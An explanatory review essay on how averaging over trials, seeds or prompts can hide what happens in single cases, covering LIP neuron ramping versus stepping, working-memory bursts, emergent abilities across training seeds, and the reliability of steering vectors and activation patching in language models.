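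If real spikes are more or less regular than a Poisson process allows, a model that assumes Poisson spiking may adjust its hidden rate to compensate. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019) allowed non-Poisson spiking in both models, and stepping was still the better fit for more neurons. But a more flexible ramping model then did about as well as stepping. The fits also made the two harder to distinguish, because a random walk with very large noise can cross from one level to another in a few milliseconds, and with so few spikes that is hard to tell from a jump.

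Whether a neuron was classified as stepping or ramping therefore depended on details that have little to do with the original question, such as whether the model allows a falling rate to level off. DIC only compares the candidate models, so a lower value doesn't show that either is close to the truth. The early count of 31 to 9 is no longer good evidence that most LIP neurons step, but the later analyses don't show that they ramp either.

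### Many neurons in one trial

Recording many neurons at once offers a way around the shortage of spikes. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that this was difficult in LIP because neurons with the same response field are scattered through the tissue. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used new probes to record up to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously while two monkeys did the dots task. They combined the neurons' activity into one weighted sum per trial. One set of weights came from fitting a ramp to each trial. This could have favoured finding ramps, but the traces were similar when they took a simple average of a fixed group of neurons, those whose response fields covered the target on the opposite side from the recording.

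The variance across the single-trial traces grew over the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation. After an adjustment for measurement noise with one free parameter, their autocorrelation was close to that of a random walk.

Variance and autocorrelation may not distinguish gradual ramps from sudden steps. Suppose a signal starts at 0 and jumps once, at a random time, up or down by h with equal chance. Its mean stays at 0, and its variance is h²·F(t), where F(t) is the probability that it has jumped by time t, so the variance has no peak midway. The covariance between its values at times s and t is h²·F(s) if s is the earlier. If the jump is equally likely at any time, F grows in proportion to time, and the mean, variance and covariance are exactly those of a random walk. Only the full distribution separates the two, because the stepping signal is always at −h, 0 or h, while a random walk has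 a bell curve of values. Latimer, Huk and Pillow had already found that a covariance analysis could not reliably tell ramping from stepping in their data.

Steinemann and colleagues therefore relied on two findings. The traces themselves look like random walks, and the signal predicted the monkey's choice about as well as a simulated random walk would. Together these make a good case for gradual accumulation in the population as a whole, but they don't settle whether each neuron ramps or steps. Latimer and colleagues had pointed out in 2015 that neurons stepping at different times within one trial could add up to a ramp, and *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* (2022) explores the same possibility with a circuit model. If the neurons stepped independently, however, their differences would largely cancel in the sum, which would then vary little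 between trials. It does vary, which implies that the neurons share some source of variation.

Similar trial averages can come from different single-trial dynamics. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) describes simultaneous recordings from LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. The two areas had similar trial averages in the dots task, apart from a large burst in the colliculus just before the eye moved. On single trials, LIP activity resembled a random walk, while the colliculus fired in bursts.

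### Working memory: sustained firing or bursts

Averaging can also make intermittent activity look continuous. Suppose a neuron has a baseline firing rate b and bursts at unpredictable times, each raising the rate by h. If a share p of trials are in a burst at any moment, the mean rate is a steady b + h·p, although the rate in a single trial switches between b and b + h.

This possibility matters for working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds. Many prefrontal neurons have a raised average firing rate throughout the delay between seeing an item and using it, and the traditional explanation is that persistent firing stores the item. *Gamma and Beta Bursts Underlie Working Memory* (Lundqvist et al., 2016) examined single trials in monkeys performing a memory task. Fast oscillations in the local electrical field, known as gamma oscillations, came in brief bursts at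 varying times. The bursts occurred at a minority of recording sites, where spiking also carried information about the remembered items. Lundqvist and colleagues concluded that discrete bursts of activity maintain the memory.

The local field sums currents from many cells, so bursts in the field don't establish that any single neuron fires in bursts. A neuron can also fall silent without interrupting the memory if others fire in the meantime. Li, Constantinidis and Murray (2021) tested for bursts in single neurons in *Trial-to-Trial Variability of Spiking Delay Activity in Prefrontal Cortex Constrains Burst-Coding Models of Working Memory*. If bursts occur at different times in different trials, they should add h²·p·(1 − p) to the variance of the rate, and spike counts should vary more during the delay. In recordings from three memory tasks, only a small fraction of neurons became burstier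 in this way, and variability across trials generally fell. This is strong evidence against randomly timed bursts as the main explanation for sustained averages in single neurons, but it doesn't rule out bursts in the coordinated activity of a population.

### Testing whether an average matters to the brain

An average that resembles no single trial might still capture something that other brain areas use. In *What does the mean mean?*, Tlaie, Shapcott and colleagues (2024) devised a test of this. They treat the response in a trial as a list of numbers, one per neuron, and average these lists over all trials with the same stimulus to make a template. They argue that if the template matters to the brain, single responses should resemble the template for their own stimulus closely enough for other areas to recognise it (reliability). The animal should also do better in trials where the resemblance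 is closer (behavioural relevance).

For the first assumption, they calculate a Specificity Index for each trial,

ρᵢ = cor(template for the correct stimulus, rᵢ) − cor(template for the wrong stimulus, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the response in trial i and cor is the ordinary correlation. The subtraction is necessary because some neurons fire more than others whatever the stimulus, and this alone makes any response resemble any template. For the second, they take a random correct trial and a random incorrect one, and let A be the probability that the correct trial has the higher index. Their Behavioural Relevance Index is

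Ω = max(A, 1 − A),

which runs from 0.5 to 1. Taking the larger value means that Ω can't fall below 0.5, so chance pushes it upwards. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect trials and no real relation, it would average about 0.55.

Tlaie and colleagues applied the test to two data sets from mice. In one, researchers used light to activate between 5 and 150 neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch, and the mice licked for a reward if they detected the stimulation. A third of the trials had no stimulation. The neurons' responses were clearly more similar to the correct template than to the wrong one. They also matched the template about as well as artificial responses drawn at random from each neuron's distribution of values. The match was closer when the mice responded correctly, both with and without stimulation. These data therefore largely met both assumptions.

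In the other data set, mice turned a small wheel to bring the higher-contrast of two striped patterns to the centre. Tlaie and colleagues picked the 14 of 71 brain areas that carried the most information about the stimulus or the choice. Single trials correlated strongly with the correct template, with medians from 0.56 to 0.89, but almost as strongly with the wrong one, and the Specificity Index rarely exceeded 0.1. Ω lay between 0.51 and 0.66 across the areas. Someone who checked only whether single trials resembled their average would have thought the average described them well.

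Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The light acted directly on the recorded area, and the mice had in effect learned to detect extra spikes there, which is close to what an average rate measures. With the striped patterns, the mice could look anywhere and moved more. Those recordings also covered only one side of the brain, although the task required comparing both sides.

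In simulations of 200 neurons, the noise level made little difference to the Specificity Index, and how much the neurons differed in their preferences mattered far more. When some neurons preferred one stimulus and some the other, the two templates were distinct and even noisy responses could match the right one, but the templates were nearly the same when all the neurons had similar preferences. The real neurons' preferences followed this pattern, with a clearer division in the light-detection data.

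When Tlaie and colleagues sorted the wheel-turning trials into two groups by similarity of neural activity and made a separate template for each, specificity rose sharply. The same stimulus apparently evoked at least two distinct patterns, and merging them in one average had contributed to the low specificity. A closer match to the new templates still did not reliably predict whether the mouse would choose correctly.

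## Training runs: smooth and sudden learning across random seeds

Psychologists encountered the averaging problem in learning curves. A group curve plots the average score on each successive block of practice, and it usually rises smoothly. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Estes warned in 1956 that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. For example, if people each discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group curve rises gradually, just as randomly timed steps in a neuron's firing rate average to a ramp.

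*Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review for neuroscientists, argues that group averages hide how quickly many animals go from naive to expert. But individual learning is not always sudden. Harris fitted a curve to each rat's response rate in a conditioning experiment, as Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) had suggested, and found that responding often started late but then increased relatively gradually.

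For neural networks, each training run is one learner. Training starts from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and goes through the examples in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so different seeds give different models from the same training setup. Graphs of ability against model size usually show a single run at each size, or at most the average of a few.

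### Two hundred models at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough models to see the whole spread of outcomes. In their main experiment, they trained small language models to add. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a model could pass only if its method worked on problems longer than those in training. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

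They trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. In one series they fixed the depth at six layers and varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer (a head is a component that draws information from earlier parts of the text). In the other they fixed the width at eight heads and varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers.

At the smallest sizes, every model failed on the longer problems. At many of the larger sizes, the scores were bimodal, with one low cluster and one high cluster. Within each size, the models in both clusters had the same architecture and training recipe and differed only in the random seed.

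### The mean of successes and failures

If p is the share of runs that succeed, then

mean = p · (mean of successes) + (1 − p) · (mean of failures).

If half the runs succeed (p = 0.5), with successes averaging 0.90 and failures 0.05, the mean is 0.475, a score no run has. The standard deviation across runs is at least 0.425. A report of "0.475 ± 0.425" would be accurate, but a reader who assumed a bell curve would wrongly expect scores to cluster around the mean.

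With these numbers the mean equals 0.05 + 0.85p, so it rises smoothly whenever p does. The mode, or most common score, stays in the low cluster until the high cluster has the taller peak, and then it jumps. If both clusters are equally narrow, the jump happens at p = 0.5, so a rise in p from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the mean from 0.43 to 0.52 and the mode from 0.05 to 0.90. If the failures are packed twice as tightly as the successes, their peak is twice as tall for the same number of runs, and the mode does not jump until p passes two thirds.

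Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition task. The mode rose sharply at a certain width or depth, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy also rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, except for a sharper change between two and three layers.

The mean rises from 0.305 to 0.475 if the chance of success, p, rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the average success stays at 0.90. It rises by the same amount if p stays at 0.5 while the average success improves from 0.56 to 0.90. In the first case, someone could get a good small model by training several and keeping the best, but this would help much less in the second case. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, an earlier workshop paper by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024), reported that depth affected the chance of success and width affected the average score of the successes.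 The 2026 paper does not repeat this claim.

Mean accuracy can also fall while the successful runs improve, if p, the share of runs that succeed, falls. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 250 random seeds at each size to count from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. As they widened the models, mean accuracy first fell and later recovered. Among runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, the mean rose with every increase in width, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding. The dip still matters to anyone who can train only one model, because that run may be one of the failures, which the average over successes leaves out.

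### A threshold that belongs to one seed

A graph with one run per size avoids the fictitious middle score, but it can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and that a researcher trains one model of each size. In about 57% of such series, the scores make a single jump from failure to success. The jump comes just before the third size in 20% of series, just before the fourth in another 20%, and just before the second and the fifth in about 9% each. In another 41% of series, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. The chance of success rises by the same amount at every step, so nothing special happens at the size where the jump appears.

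Reusing one seed number at every size does not help because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the same number gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. In their counting runs, scores jumped suddenly with size for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another. They chose these two seeds as extremes out of 250, so the pair shows that both patterns can occur, but not how often.

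The mean of a few seeds is likely to be close to the mode only when one outcome dominates. If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.3, failure is the most common outcome, but three seeds all fail only 34% of the time. Estimating p to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 100 runs when p is near 0.5.

### The dip test

Sorting runs by whether they score above 20% always produces a lower and a higher group, even if the scores form one broad hump. Some other evidence has to establish that there are two clusters. Hartigan's dip test starts from the cumulative distribution Fₙ(x), the share of the n runs that score x or less, and measures how far it lies from the closest distribution with a single peak:

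D = min over single-peaked G of [ max over x of |Fₙ(x) − G(x)| ].

If half the runs have one score and half have another, the dip statistic D is 0.25, its largest possible value. Researchers usually test whether an observed D is larger than chance would produce by comparing it with the D values of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution.

The test can miss a small cluster. If 10% of runs have one score and 90% have another, D is only 0.05, and with 80 runs chance alone produces dips of a few hundredths. A significant result rules out a single peak but doesn't show how many clusters there are or why they formed.

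For the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues relied on histograms and smoothed curves of the scores. They reported the dip test for two other experiments, which used models closer to ordinary language models.

### Eighty restarts of a pretrained model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from finished Qwen2.5 models. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture.

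Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model depended on the share of exam questions. At a 5% share, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing achieves 25%, and the models near zero had not learned to give an answer in the required form. The gap between the clusters is therefore largely due to whether the models followed the format, though some in the upper cluster had also recovered part of the knowledge that the questions test.

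The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the correct answer, and the dip test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). At the 10% share, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above the guessing level, but its runs formed two clusters when the share was smaller. The results for this larger model may come from fewer runs, since the main text reports 80 seeds for both models but an appendix reports 20 per mixture, apparently for the larger one.

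In the other experiment, the mean itself jumped. Small models trained from scratch learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. English grammar requires moving the main auxiliary verb ("does"), but a model could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first ("doesn't"). All the question examples in training fitted both rules, and Zhao and colleagues varied the share of other sentences whose structure favours the grammatical rule. When that share reached 10%, mean accuracy on sentences that separate the rules jumped from near 0% to about 80%, with the 80 seeds divided between the two rules. The mean is only sure to change smoothly if p and the two cluster means do, and here p did not.

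With the share at 90%, the three-layer models formed one cluster around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, and the dip test on their loss was again significant. If 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean accuracy would also have been about 70%, although no six-layer run would have scored near that.

### Emergence or an artefact of the metric

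These results bear on a long dispute about emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2022) hold that models gain these abilities at a particular size, while Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) call them a mirage produced mainly by how researchers measure performance.

The sceptical argument does not depend on averaging over runs. Suppose a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is q⁴⁰, which is 1% when q is 0.90, 13% when q is 0.95 and 67% when q is 0.99. A steady improvement in per-digit accuracy therefore looks sudden if only perfect answers count. Scoring only perfect answers could also split the scores into two clusters, one nearer 0 and one nearer 1, even if per-digit accuracy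 forms a single cluster.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. They took the highest loss on any digit in each test problem, then averaged over problems. The two clusters remained. A continuous score can still split one cluster into two if it follows an S-shaped curve. For example, if the log-odds of the right digit followed one very wide bell curve across runs, the probabilities would pile up near 0 and near 1. Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters when they used the lowest probability of any digit, which makes this explanation less likely because probability and loss stretch the bottom of the scale very differently. In the exam experiment, the loss revealed clusters among low-scoring models that accuracy had hidden.

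The sceptics' remedy of using better metrics thus fails on these tasks. Such metrics smooth out many jumps, but some differences between models remain. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, since they found, according to Zhao and colleagues, that 8% of the most sudden tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed emergent.

Those who see emergence as real must also accept that the size at which a jump appears may not be the size at which learning becomes possible. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers or at two heads, well below the sizes at which most seeds succeeded. They appeared abruptly at this point, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on the longer sequences, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained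 on. The plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* on the conference website says the switch "isn't really sudden at all", which fits the gradual rise in the chance of success better than the abrupt appearance of the first successful runs.

Even the minimum is an estimate, because if none of 200 runs succeeds, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Training for longer might also change the minimum.

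### Fully pretrained models

The restarted Qwen models are an imperfect stand-in for independent training runs. They kept most of their original weights, so they began nearly alike, and they were relearning a skill that the original model already had. These runs show that a real language model can end up in one of two clusters depending on the seed, but they don't measure how likely a model trained from scratch would be to acquire the skill.

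*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on full pretraining. It uses Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. One task was to finish a repeated string of digits. A model counted as having the skill if it gave the correct next token (a fragment of text) the highest probability.

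Some of the smaller models never learned to finish the string. At 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten seeds learned it, but at scattered times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Late checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise may have taken several hundred steps, but that is still less than 1% of training.

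Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. When they copied the patterns of a few heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement. This shows that the model changed as well as the score. They tested one prompt at a time because scores on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, even within a single run, and averaging them would have blurred the jumps. The tasks were simple and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the study leaves open whether larger models learn harder skills in the same way.

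Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined what appear to be the same fifty runs and stressed their stability. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was largely consistent across seeds, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss had spiked during training. But the seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

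κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and it settled at about 0.5 on two of the benchmarks. If four options are equally popular, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on 62.5% of questions. Two seeds can thus have the same score and still differ on three questions in eight.

Their rule for finding unusual runs can also miss an even split between success and failure, though it can detect a lone failure. It flags any run more than two standard deviations from the mean for runs of its size on a given benchmark. If five of ten seeds succeed and five fail, every run lies about one standard deviation from the mean, so the rule flags none of them. The narrow spread of the benchmark scores is therefore better evidence of stability than the small number of outliers.

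Evidence from larger models is scarce. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters each, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public.

### Sudden changes inside a smooth loss curve

The loss that developers watch during training is an average over every token in a large sample of text, so it covers more than a benchmark does. If the loss on single examples drops suddenly but at different times, the average can still fall smoothly.

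*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes such a case in a model trained to fill in missing words. Its loss on held-out text declined smoothly, while its performance on phrases went through clear transitions, one after another for contexts of different lengths. In a comparison model the transitions seemed to happen all at once, possibly because the researchers saved checkpoints less often in that period. Sparse checkpoints can make separate events look simultaneous, which is the opposite of the error that averaging causes.

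Separating the examples may not be enough, because predicting a single token can depend on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also split each token's loss by direction in the space of the model's weights. Let b be a fixed direction of unit length. Between two checkpoints, the part of the change in loss that comes from movement along b is approximately

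(b · gradient of the token's loss) × (b · change in the weights),

where the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. They added a correction for curvature, summed these changes over training, and grouped tokens whose curves for a given direction had similar shapes.

One test used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves sorted them fairly well by digit position but did not isolate carrying, which means adding a 1 from the previous column. In the best group, 51% of tokens involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction as well raised this to 97%. About 36% of the groups formed this way had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

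Selection may have inflated the results of both comparisons. Kangaslahti and colleagues regrouped the tokens for each of up to 50 directions, so the best group came from many more candidates. For each direction, they also dropped the tokens whose loss had risen along it, an average of 2,361 out of 5,000. The carrying result does not depend only on the best group, because one of the first two directions already gave a group in which 90% of tokens involved a carry.

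The count of late breakthroughs is less reliable. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's rate of change shifts most, but even a smooth curve with some noise has such a moment. In pure noise, it would fall on average halfway through training, at about step 5,000, and would count as a late breakthrough. The ordinary loss curves produced no late breakthroughs, but the curves for single directions could be noisier. The plotted curves are more convincing than the count because some of them do drop suddenly.

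Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Along one direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, then both trends reversed. Averaging over both groups would have cancelled much of this movement. The method needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), which they expect to be difficult with larger models.

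## Steering and patching: average effects over many prompts

Researchers can change an activation inside a trained language model during a run, either to control the model or to see from its output which parts produce a behaviour. They usually report the average effect over hundreds of prompts. This average can be clearly positive even if the change does nothing, or the opposite of what they wanted, on a large share of the prompts.

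### Building and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations at one layer to push the model towards a behaviour. A popular method, contrastive activation addition, starts from questions with two answers, labelled A and B, one of which matches the behaviour. For example, if the behaviour is a preference for immediate rewards, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

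The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with the matching answer's letter already filled in and once with the other letter, and records the activations at that letter. If a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) and a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) are the activations for question i with the matching and the other answer, the steering vector is their mean difference over n questions:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)].

Averaging should cancel what is specific to individual questions and keep what the behaviour has in common across them. The researcher then gives the model a new question and, without changing the model's weights, adds λv to the activations at the same layer, where λ sets the strength.

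The effect is usually measured in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference on prompt i is

mᵢ = logit(yᵢ⁺) − logit(yᵢ⁻).

This is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. It is 0 when they are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 2.7. The effect of steering on prompt i is the change

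Δᵢ = mᵢ with steering − mᵢ without steering.

The mean effect is the average of Δᵢ over the test prompts. The share of prompts with Δᵢ below zero shows how often steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other. A negative effect doesn't always change the model's choice. For example, if the logit difference falls from 4 to 3.5 and only the two answers are possible, the probability of the desired answer falls from 98% to 97%.

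Models compute logits before sampling a token, so the same prompt gives the same Δᵢ each time. A negative effect on one prompt is therefore not sampling noise, although a small change in wording might reverse it.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early work on steering mostly reported aggregate effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say their paper, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, was the first to analyse how the effect varies between individual prompts. They built vectors for 40 datasets, most of which test a model's stated personality or attitudes, and applied them to two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each prompt, they tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit difference. A negative slope means that increasing the strength moves the model away from the desired answer on that prompt.

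Every dataset had prompts with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half. The slopes usually formed one cluster in datasets with a high median slope, but were more often bimodal in datasets with a low one, such as the dataset on immediate rewards. Sometimes one of the two clusters lay below zero. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives a similar example from a dataset on gun rights, in which the average rose smoothly with steering strength while a significant fraction of the prompts moved the opposite way.

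The averages were nevertheless reproducible. When Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by how well steering worked, the rankings for Llama and Qwen correlated at 0.77, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The rankings also largely held when the test prompts included added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The mean therefore shows which behaviours are easier to steer, but not which prompts will respond.

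### The letter in front of the answer

Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors had picked up features of the question format. They had randomly assigned the matching answer to A in half of the questions and B in the other half, and had done the same with "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. Even so, the letter often strongly affected how well steering worked. Steering worked better when the desired answer was B on questions about whether the model would accept a change to its goals, and when it was A on a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model.

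Here the answer letter affects Δᵢ, the change due to steering, and recalibrating the model's initial preference between the letters would not remove this effect. It differs from the known tendency of language models to favour certain answer positions. An ordinary preference for B is present with and without steering, so it cancels in Δᵢ.

Suppose adding a vector raises the logit difference in favour of the desired answer by 0.5, and also raises the logit of B relative to A by 1, whatever B stands for. The total change is then +1.5 when the desired answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the mean change is +0.5, even though the vector lowers the logit difference on half of the prompts. Balancing the test set cancels the effect of the letter in the mean, but each prompt's result still includes it.

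Balancing the training questions cancels the average difference between the activations at the two letters, but adding the remaining vector to a new run can still make one letter more likely. On some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variance between prompts, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

### Other ways of writing the training prompts

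If the question format is part of the problem, better training prompts might help. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of prompt in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The prompts differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether they began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether they included five worked examples. Using the Llama-2-7b chat model, they built a vector from each kind of prompt for each of 36 datasets, with 250 questions per vector, and tested it on 500 other questions.

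Every kind of vector had a positive effect when averaged over all the datasets, and none was clearly better than the rest. But between 29% and 43% of the test samples moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt.

The mean effect can be positive even when steering fails on many prompts. If the effects were normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share below zero would be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −μ/σ. A share of 29% then corresponds to a σ of about 1.8 times the mean, and a share of 43% to a σ of about 5.7 times the mean. Even in the second case, the mean over 500 prompts would lie almost four standard errors above zero, so a researcher could report a highly significant steering effect even though steering fails on 43% of prompts.

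The figures of 29% to 43% are averages over very different datasets, and the share on single datasets ran from 3% to 50%. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives more detail on the same experiments. For the six datasets that responded best, the mean effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of samples moved the wrong way. For the six that responded worst, about half of the samples moved the wrong way, and the mean effect was negative for some kinds of prompt.

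The thesis also compares the vectors with each other using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to work well on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. Their effects on individual prompts were much less correlated, and for some pairs the correlation was negative. Results from a single vector are therefore not enough to sort prompts into steerable and unsteerable ones.

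### When the activation differences disagree

A steering vector is already an average of activation differences over training questions. If the difference is some vector u for seven of ten questions and −u for the other three, the mean is 0.4u. Adding this mean pushes every run towards u, including runs on questions like those three, where the behaviour lies in the direction of −u.

Braun measured how well the differences agree by the average cosine similarity between each dᵢ and v. Across the 36 datasets, greater agreement went with larger mean effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way. He also divided the average length of the differences by the length of their mean,

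M = (average of |dᵢ|) / |v|,

which is 1 if all the differences point the same way and grows as they cancel. M was about 2 for the datasets that responded best to steering and more than 4 for those that responded worst.

These ratios can be converted into angles. If every difference has the same length L, then averaging dᵢ · v over the questions gives |v|² = L|v|c, where c is the average cosine similarity with v. Hence c = |v|/L = 1/M. Assuming equal lengths is reasonable, since they varied little within a dataset. An M of 4 gives an average similarity of 0.25, and an M of 2 gives 0.5, or a typical angle of about 60 degrees. So even in the best datasets, the vector was only a rough match for most of the differences averaged to produce it.

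The average similarity between the differences for two separate questions is about c², which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. So in the worst datasets, the differences were close to perpendicular on average. Such low agreement can occur when a dataset mixes opposed behaviours, as in the example with u and −u, or when every difference contains a small common part and a large part specific to its question, and it isn't enough to tell which of these is the cause.

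Another predictor is how well v separates the two sets of activations. Braun projected the activations for matching and non-matching answers onto the line through their means and calculated

d′ = (distance between the two means) / √(average of the two variances).

Steering was more reliable where d′ was high. Where d′ was low, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily along the steering direction, but classifiers trained to separate them found other directions with little or no overlap. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the overlap was measured on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation vector has 4,096 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

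Braun concludes that a constant shift is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent along one direction. The comparison of prompt types complicates this explanation, because prompts with an instruction or worked examples produced activation differences that agreed more closely, but the resulting vectors did not steer more reliably. The same instruction may add a similar shift to every difference, which would raise the agreement without making the vector a better match for the behaviour in the test questions. Agreement may therefore help identify behaviours that are hard to steer, at least for this model and this kind of prompt, but raising it is not enough to make steering work.

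### Replacing one activation at a time

Activation patching tests whether a component affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, then repeats one run with a single activation replaced by its value from the other run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes it as the standard causal test for locating the parts of a model that drive a behaviour.

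The prompt "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". Replacing "Tom gave" with "Anna gave" changes the answer to "Tom". A researcher can run the altered prompt, insert one component's activation from the original run, and measure how far the logit difference moves back towards "Anna". A large movement is evidence that the component carries information the model uses to choose the name. Some studies patch in the other direction, from the altered run into the original. In both cases, the result depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the component.

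Patching every component on every prompt takes too long in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient. If M is the output score, a the current activation and a′ its replacement, the estimate is

(gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a).

This estimate treats the score as a straight line between a and a′. If the score curves, the estimate is wrong, and if it curves the same way on most prompts, averaging over more of them will not remove the error. Zhang and Wang calculate the largest part of the omitted curvature and divide its size by the size of the estimate. When this ratio is close to 1, the error may be about as large as the estimated effect.

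### Padding a dataset

Even exact patching leaves the problem of combining the results. Suppose an intervention has a mean effect of μ on n prompts, and a researcher adds m prompts on which it has no effect. The mean over the larger set is

nμ / (n + m).

It becomes smaller but keeps its sign, however many prompts the researcher adds.

The name-order feature from the note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* is an example. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Patching studies of the two-name task typically use some prompts in which the recipient comes first ("Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to") and others in which the giver comes first ("Tom and Anna went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to"). The feature was involved only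 when the giver came first.

If removing such a feature lowers the logit difference by 1.0 in one word order and by 0 in the other, and the dataset has equal numbers of each, the mean effect is 0.5. The mean would also be 0.5 if the feature contributed 0.5 to every prompt, or 2.0 to a quarter of them and 0 to the rest, or +1.0 to three quarters and −1.0 to the rest. With the same mean, the feature might identify the recipient in general, or it might handle one arrangement of names while another component handles the other.

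A significance test on the mean does little to rule out an effect confined to a few prompts. If an intervention has an effect of 1.0 on 50 prompts and 0 on another 950, the mean is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.007, which puts it seven standard errors from zero. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the average effect is zero, but this is a much weaker conclusion than that the component is generally involved in the task.

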